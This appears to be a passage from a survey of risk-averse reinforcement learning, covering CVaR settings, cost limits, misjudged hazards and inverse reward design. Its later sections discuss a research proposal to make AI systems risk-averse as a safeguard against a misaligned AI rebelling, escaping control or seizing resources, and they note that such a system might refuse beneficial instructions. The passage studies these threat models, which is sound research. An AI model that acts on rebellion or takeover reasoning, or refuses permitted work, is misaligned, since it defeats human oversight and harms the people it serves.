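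In Schubert and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots, the best α depended on the robot. They varied each robot's weight and the friction of its feet from one episode to the next, and trained every agent five times. Of the three fixed levels, 0.25 worked best for a four-legged robot and 0.75 did poorly, while 0.75 worked best for a one-legged hopping robot and 0.25 fell short.

The best level also depends on the sensors and the training method. In an indoor drone test by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, the best fixed level was 0.5 for a standard network and 1 for one trained with their new method.

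### A limit on the worst costs

A designer can instead state how much harm is acceptable and let training find the weight. The agent then receives two separate signals, a reward for the task and a cost for unsafe events, and solves:

maximise the average return, subject to CVaR(α) of the total cost ≤ c

For costs, CVaR averages the highest fraction α. A limit of c = 10 with α = 0.25 means that the worst quarter of episodes may have at most ten unsafe events on average. Algorithms usually handle this by maximising:

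average return − λ × (CVaR of cost − c)

The algorithm raises λ while the tail cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer still has to choose α and c, but c is in units that people can check. Separating cost from reward also solves the earlier problem of the corridor with the queue, because the algorithm no longer treats a long wait like a crash.

Enwerem and colleagues add the ordinary learning error to a term based on the tail cost and a cost threshold, in fixed proportions. This is simpler to program, but the designer has to tune the proportions.

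*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests tail limits on two simulated courses from Safety-Gymnasium. In one, a robot had to reach a goal among fixed hazards, and in the other, a robot had to press the right button among fixed and moving hazards. The limit was 10 for all agents. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Limit applies to | Goal: reward | Goal: average cost | Goal: worst-quarter cost | Button: reward | Button: average cost | Button: worst-quarter cost |
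|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| Worst half | 34.2 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| Worst quarter | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On the goal course, the strictest limit cut the worst-quarter cost by two thirds and reduced the reward by 7%. On the button course, applying the limit to the worst quarter instead of the worst half reduced the reward by 19% but hardly changed the worst-quarter cost, which was still above the limit.

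These comparisons make the tail limits look slightly better than they are, because the agents with a limit on average cost exceeded it on both courses and so were less safe than intended. The results also show that training may fail to meet a limit, so the final agent needs a separate test. The method does not guarantee safety during training.

A tail limit can also stop an agent from learning the task. The same study used a version of the guarded maze with costs. The short path cost 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always cost 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path cost 4.7 on average, just under the limit of 5, but 20 in the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long path met the tail limit.

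An existing method for tail limits found the long path in six of ten training runs with the more frequent guard. When the guard appeared in only 10% of episodes, it found the path in three, and agents could end up taking neither path. The failures probably occurred because the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and stopped trying it. A modified version explored using optimistic estimates, high for reward and low for cost. It found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the rarer one.

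### Changing α along the way

A robot may need caution beside a wall and none in an empty hall. Lin and colleagues therefore let the distance d to the nearest obstacle set α, with a sensor range of 10 metres:

α = d/10 if d ≤ 10, and α = 1 otherwise

At the hardest level of the boat test, this rule succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 78% for the best fixed setting and 76% for the risk-neutral boat. The margin over the best fixed setting is about one standard error.

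The gain did not last. In the 2026 version of the test, the rule succeeded in 74.0% of runs with standard training, compared with 73.3% at a fixed α of 1. With the new training, it succeeded in 80.0%, compared with 82.7%. It did clearly worse in the indoor drone test, where the drones had only four distance sensors. The last column of the table shows the runs that ended in neither success nor collision, presumably because they timed out.

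| Training and rule | Success | Collisions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best fixed α (0.5) | 70.2% | 6.2% | 23.7% |
| Standard, α from distance | 63.3% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| New, best fixed α (1) | 84.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| New, α from distance | 75.7% | 5.2% | 19.2% |

With standard training, the distance rule did worse on both collisions and success. With the new training, it lowered the collision rate by 2.3 percentage points but also lowered the success rate by 8.3 points, mostly because more drones failed to finish. Some owners would accept that trade-off. A fixed level also has an unfair advantage if the experimenters picked it using the same test results.

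The flights probably went unfinished because something is nearly always close in a cluttered room. The rule then keeps α low for most of the flight, and the drone behaves much like one with a strict fixed setting. Zhang, Chang and colleagues also note that a few distance readings may give little information about hidden dangers.

The distance rule doesn't approximate static CVaR either. When bad luck pushes an agent towards a pit, static CVaR makes the agent less cautious, whereas the distance rule makes it more cautious.

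Another rule sets α from the spread of the lower part of the predicted returns, so the agent becomes more careful when the bad outcomes look uncertain. In the 2026 tests, it roughly matched the best fixed α for the drones. But with standard training at the hardest boat level, the boat using this rule succeeded in only 65.3% of runs, compared with 73.3% for the risk-neutral boat.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues propose to avoid choosing α at all. For each action, their agent considers every set of quantile weights within a certain distance ρ of equal weights, and uses the set that gives the lowest score. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For small ρ, the score is approximately:

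average return − √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the return

At the hardest boat level, this agent succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 82.7% for the best fixed settings, a difference of six successes in 150 layouts. In the drone test, the gain was a third of a percentage point. The designer now has to set ρ instead of α, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues chose it using separate validation layouts. For the boat they used 0.005, which subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation. If returns were Gaussian, that would be about as cautious as CVaR at α = 0.95.

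Wang and colleagues' controller adjusts α to find an action that satisfies its safety rule. At each step, it starts with α near zero and raises it only until some action qualifies, up to a fixed maximum. It therefore becomes less strict in a dense crowd, where Lin and colleagues' boat would become stricter. The controller also uses a safety zone that grows when an obstacle approaches. With both features, the robot succeeded in 91.7% of runs and collided in 5.8%. With the same zone but α fixed at 0.99, it succeeded in 74.1% and collided in 5.2%. Adjusting α therefore let the robot finish many more runs with only slightly more collisions.

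Schubert and colleagues adjusted the agent's caution according to how unfamiliar a state is. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The prediction error u is small in states that resemble the agent's experience and large in new ones. The agent sets α = exp(−u), so it is nearly risk-neutral in familiar states and more cautious in unfamiliar ones.

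On a difficult walking course, this agent fell less often than all the others throughout training. By the end it had a quarter as many falls as the risk-neutral agent and a seventh as many as agents with a fixed α below 1. It earned slightly less reward than agents with α = 0.5 or 0.75, because reward there depended mainly on distance covered. On an easier course it earned 23% more than an agent with α = 0.25, but less than the risk-neutral agent.

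An agent that is cautious in unfamiliar places may not visit them often enough for them to become familiar, and this weakness of the method is hard to avoid. On the four-legged robot with constant weight and friction, the agent stayed cautious in some training runs and learned much less than in others. Schubert and colleagues suggest combining the method with a separate technique for exploration.

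## When the hazard is misjudged or the reward does not mark it

Most of the agents described so far were given the probability of the hazard or could learn it, and they lost reward when they hit the hazard. A risk parameter protects an agent less when the agent's probability estimates are wrong, and may not protect it at all when hitting the hazard does not reduce the reward.

### Why caution covers some errors

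As noted earlier, every coherent risk measure equals the lowest average return over some set of altered probabilities. This is its dual form. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and return Gᵢ, the dual form of CVaR is:

CVaR(α) = min over q of Σ qᵢGᵢ, where each qᵢ is at most pᵢ/α and the qᵢ add up to 1

At α = 0.25, no outcome can become more than four times as likely as the agent thinks. On the edge route of the three-route example, the agent expects to hit the hazard in 5% of walks. Within that limit, the average is lowest when this rises to 20%, which gives −10 − 0.2 × 50 = −20, the route's CVaR.

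A CVaR agent therefore also prepares for hazards that are more likely than it estimates. Suppose the agent believes that the hazard rates are 5% on the edge route and 1% on the middle route, but both are really three times as high. The true averages are −17.5 on the edge route, −14.5 on the middle route and −16 on the detour. A risk-neutral agent still takes the edge route, which is actually the worst of the three, while an agent with α = 0.25 takes the middle route, which is the best. Choosing the middle route over the edge route would have lowered the agent's average by 1 if the estimates had been right, but here it raises the average by 3.

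Other objectives alter the probabilities in different ways. The expected worst of N treats a hazard of probability p as if it had probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so N = 2 raises 5% to 9.75%. The entropic objective isn't coherent, but it has a similar form:

score = min over Q of { average return under Q + (1/β) × KL(Q‖P) }

P is the agent's own distribution, Q is an altered one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The alterations have no fixed limit, but larger ones add a larger penalty term, which shrinks as β increases.

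Nested CVaR can alter the probabilities at every step, which matters when an error compounds. If each slip is twice as likely as the agent thinks, three slips in a row are eight times as likely as it thinks. A nested agent allows for this error at α = 0.5, but a static agent needs α = 0.125.

If the agent estimates that a fall has zero probability, the fall has no weight in CVaR at any value of α, because zero divided by α is still zero.

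### An underwater robot with a misjudged danger

In September 2026, Patel and Ruszczyński tested a risk-averse agent under a danger it had not trained for. Their simulated underwater robot gathers information at collection points on a grid and delivers it at transmission points. Every step carries the same chance of destruction, wherever the robot is. A shortest-path algorithm plans the robot's movements, so the agent learns only whether to go to the nearest unvisited collection point or the nearest transmission point.

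During training, a discount factor of 0.95 represented a 5% chance of destruction per step, and no robot was actually destroyed. The risk-averse agent used the expected worst of N with N = 2, and the risk-neutral agent used N = 1. The table gives their results in 300 new environments. The shortfall is the average amount by which the reward fell below its mean, counting rewards above the mean as zero shortfall.

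| Chance of destruction per step | Mean reward, risk-neutral | Mean reward, risk-averse | Shortfall, risk-neutral | Shortfall, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 229.29 | 219.99 | 742.44 | 719.13 |
| 5% | 127.18 | 129.41 | 211.12 | 186.22 |
| 10% | 38.03 | 51.65 | 122.26 | 111.70 |

The risk-averse agent earned 4% less than the risk-neutral one when there was no chance of destruction, but 36% more when the chance was 10% per step. In sample runs, the risk-averse agent delivered its information at the nearest transmission point instead of carrying a large load a long way, so it had less information to lose if it was destroyed.

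For a risk-neutral agent, discounting by 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% chance of destruction. In the 5% test, that agent therefore faced roughly the danger it had trained for, and the two agents performed nearly equally. Only the 10% test shows what happens when the danger is greater than expected.

The gain at 10% is also uncertain. The two agents' means differ by only 13.6, and if their results were independent, the shortfalls would imply a standard error of at least 19 for that difference. Using the same environments for both agents makes the comparison more precise, but it is unclear by how much.

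Patel and Ruszczyński attribute the gain to the dual form, arguing that its altered probabilities happen to include the more dangerous world. This is doubtful, because the next states sampled in training never included destruction, and no reweighting of them could make it more likely. The amount of information found at each point did vary, and caution about it may have led the agent to deliver early, which also helps when a robot may be destroyed.

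Because the danger was the same everywhere, the experiment doesn't show whether the cautious robot would keep further from a hazard.

### A hazard with too little data

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, by Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), includes a task in which a simulated car crosses a large map. The direct route runs through a belt of dangerous cells twelve rows deep. Each cell in the belt has a 1.2% chance of a crash that ends the drive, so 13.5% of drives on this route crash. The reward is −1 for each step, −40 for a crash and +300 for reaching the goal. The direct route takes 91 steps and returns 169.4 on average, while a detour takes 136 steps and always returns 164.

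When these numbers are known, a risk-neutral agent takes the direct route. A CVaR agent with α = 0.1 takes the detour, because the worst tenth of drives on the direct route all end in a crash.

In the experiment, the agents estimated the crash probabilities from a fixed dataset with k observations of each dangerous cell. One CVaR agent used each cell's observed crash frequency as its estimate. It drove through the belt at every k up to 67, and at k = 90 it still did so in 73% of the 30 repetitions. It avoided the belt reliably only from k = 167.

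Another CVaR agent used a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. For each cell, it kept every crash probability that made the observations at least 15% as likely as the best estimate did. If a cell has had no crashes in k observations, the highest probability in the set is:

1 − 0.15^(1/k)

This is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The agent planned for the worst probabilities in its set, took the detour from the first observation onwards and never crashed.

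The frequency-based agent did so badly partly because it estimated each cell's crash rate separately. The belt has 329 dangerous cells, so at k = 67 the data contained about 22,000 observations and 265 crashes. But about 45% of the cells had no recorded crash, and the agent could plan a path through cells that looked safe only by luck. Pooling data from all the cells would have given a good estimate of the 1.2% crash rate by k = 8, so an agent that uses a single estimate for all the cells doesn't always need 167 observations per cell.

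The credal agent's caution would reduce its return if the belt were harmless. The direct route would then return 209, but by a rough calculation the agent would keep taking the detour until it had nearly a thousand observations of every cell in the belt. It also needs a lot of data about the detour, because small uncertainties about many cells add up. Even with 10,000 crash-free observations of each safe cell, a crash rate of 2.5% over the whole detour remained plausible.

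### Known chance and ignorance

The two CVaR agents were equally averse to known chance, but only the one with the credal set was also averse to ignorance. These attitudes need separate settings, α for known chance and the plausibility threshold (here 15%) for ignorance. The table shows the effect of each combination on this map.

| | Uses the best estimate | Plans for the worst plausible probabilities |
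|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | Takes the direct route | Avoids the belt until it knows the crash rate almost exactly, then takes the direct route |
| α = 0.1 | Crosses the belt until it has recorded enough crashes, then takes the detour | Takes the detour throughout |

Löhr and colleagues tested every combination except α = 1 with a credal set, whose behaviour follows from the average returns.

Schubert and colleagues' rule lowers α in unfamiliar states. It uses one number for both purposes, so it can't protect the agent from a hazard missing from its estimates.

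A simulated hospital task from Löhr and colleagues shows the same limit. A program decided whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care, and the most heavily penalized mistake was sending home a patient with sepsis. The training data included between 0 and 120 cases of an unusual form of sepsis. A method that trained on its worst losses avoided disasters only when the data included some of these cases. With the credal method, the average loss on the worst tenth of decisions stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 regardless of the number of cases.

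### Hazards that the reward leaves out

More accurate probability estimates don't help if the agent loses nothing by hitting the hazard. Without the penalty of 50 in the three-route example, every walk returns −10 on the edge route, −13 on the middle route and −16 on the detour. The return distribution then has no bad tail to avoid, so the agent takes the edge route at every α, β and N, and hits the hazard in 5% of walks.

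Such omissions are easy to make because designers usually write a reward with particular environments in mind. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than following it literally.

The agent assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the written reward and w a possible true reward, then:

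P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃ given w)

P(w̃ given w) is high when the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment scores well under w.

The main example is a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward with grass and dirt paths in mind, but the agent later meets lava, which was absent from the training environment. Possible true rewards that differ only in how they value lava would all have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about lava. The agent remains uncertain whether lava is good, harmless or terrible.

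When the reward does not mark a hazard, risk aversion can help if the agent applies it to its uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the agent sample possible rewards and choose the path with the best worst-case score. In their experiments, this agent entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally.

Suppose a short path takes 10 steps at −1 each and crosses two lava cells, while a path around the lava takes 16 steps. The agent considers it equally likely that lava is worth +5, 0 or −5 per cell. The short path scores 0, −10 or −20, so an agent that maximizes the average score takes it, because its average of −10 is better than the longer path's −16. An agent that considers only the worst case goes around, because −16 is better than −20.

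CVaR over the possible rewards lies between these extremes. In this example, the agent goes around the lava when α is below about 0.56. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses a similar idea. The agent infers possible rewards from demonstrations and balances its average score over them against the CVaR.

An agent of this kind may avoid anything new, including a harmless bridge or a faster road. To avoid the lava, it also has to recognise that the lava is new. If its sensors give the same readings for lava as for dirt, the agent will treat the lava as dirt and walk across it.

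*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by letting the agent ask questions. The agent repeatedly chooses a set of candidate rewards that it expects to learn the most from, and the designer picks one. This worked substantially better than the original method in new test environments. The designer's answers still depend on how an agent would behave under each candidate in the training environment, so the agent learns little from them about terrain that never appears there.

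### A proposal to make AI systems risk-averse about resources

Risk aversion has also been proposed as a safeguard for AI systems in general, with losses measured in money or computing power. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) suggest training systems to be risk-averse about the resources they control, as extra protection in case a system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

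A misaligned system might try to escape human control and seize resources for its own goals. The proposal is to offer such systems resources in return for cooperating. Suppose a system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that it would be left with nothing if the rebellion failed. If the system is risk-neutral about resources, the developers would have to offer more than half of what it could seize.

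A risk-averse system would accept far less. Thornley and MacAskill recommend exponential utility, which is the basis of the entropic objective. Its form is 1 − exp(−βw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Their main example uses β = 0.01, which makes the system value a coin flip for $100 at about $38.

The system's utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, the offer is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about ten cents a day.

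Just as an entropic agent can ignore past rewards, this system can ignore what it already owns and any unrelated risks it faces, so trainers can judge its choices without knowing about either. If it rejects a gamble, it also rejects any number of independent copies of that gamble, whereas some other risk-averse agents would accept a long enough series.

CVaR would work badly here, because it scales with the prize. At any α above 0.5, the rebellion's score includes some share of the prize, so a large enough prize pushes that score above the $394. At α of 0.49 or below, both options score zero. The system prefers to cooperate only when α is between 0.49 and 0.5. This proposal needs the entropic objective's sensitivity to scale, though that sensitivity is inconvenient for a robot's designer.

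### Objections to the proposal

The argument works only if the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it sees a 51% chance of being paid and a 60% chance of rebelling successfully, no payment is large enough, even if the 60% is a wild overestimate. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful systems might be too confident to bargain with. They hope to make deals with weaker systems first and have them help with safety research.

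The system must also believe the offer. Developers control nearly everything it sees, and it may have seen many fake offers in tests. Thornley and MacAskill recommend actually paying, both in training and in use, to build a record of paying that a capable system could check.

Too much risk aversion creates a different problem, because it can lead a system to prefer a small, likely gain from theft to a larger, less certain reward for cooperating. Suppose a system can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With risk aversion of β = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about β = 0.07 it steals. The acceptable range of β is still wide. Even at β = 0.000001, an offer of about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, would be enough to prevent a rebellion.

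A risk-averse system may also behave in ways people would not call cautious. If it cared only about human welfare, it might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that such a system might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation and favour systems that follow instructions within fixed rules.

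An intelligent system might also reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill admit that the preference seems unwise, but reply that it is consistent, so nobody could exploit the system through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

The most serious objection is that developers can offer a system gambles over small sums during training, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. They have to hope that caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones.

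### What the tests on language models found

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to make risk-averse choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. One option, labelled "Cooperate" in the analysis, gave a better chance of a smaller gain.

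| Method | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No risk-aversion training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked risk-averse answers) | about 70% |
| Tie training (the same, with some questions where the best options are tied) | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Activation steering (changing the model's internal activations as it runs) | 39% |

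The experimenters found similar effects in four other models. Low-stakes training clearly carried over, but even with the best methods, the model chose another option about three times in ten. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that this is too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model learned exponential utility. In one medium-stakes question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, it loses its entire balance. With β = 0.01, a loss of $70,000 matters so much that the right answer is the option with the smaller chance of loss, so a model could answer such questions correctly by always choosing that option.

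Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character that accepts good bets but avoids long shots. They then used a copy of the model with the description in its prompt to teach a copy without it. The training used open-ended situations rather than choices between two options with numerical probabilities.

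Four models were tested on questions in new formats, some of which replaced the numbers with words such as "likely" or required the model to act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the original menus. These were the best of twelve versions, so the figures overstate how well character training typically works. On the two Gemma models, menu training worked as well as character training or better.

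As side effects of the training, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time it was tested on gambles close to its intended point of indifference.

Without special training, many recent models are close to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, but its answers depended more on how the question was presented.

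### Choosing a gamble and steering past a hazard

In most of these tests, the model reads a list of outcomes with their probabilities and makes one choice. A robot near a cliff has to notice the hazard itself, estimate the chance of a slip and keep control over many steps.

In the three-route example, an agent with α = 0.1 chooses the detour if a menu lists the edge route's 5% chance of a hit. If the agent instead has to learn the risk from ten walks along the edge, there is a 60% chance that it never hits the hazard. It may then estimate the risk as zero and stay on the edge, even though its α is the same.

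A question about a single gamble also doesn't test whether a model accounts for small risks that add up along a route. Mikaelson and colleagues used only 50% gambles, so their results don't cover rare disasters. They warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) addresses part of this gap by comparing the choices 20 language models make when a gamble is described to them and when they have to judge it from experience. Judging from experience is closer to what a robot has to do, though the models still don't have to steer.

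Even a small change of format can undo the training. In one test, Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu and asked the models to divide a budget themselves. The models trained on menus often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble.
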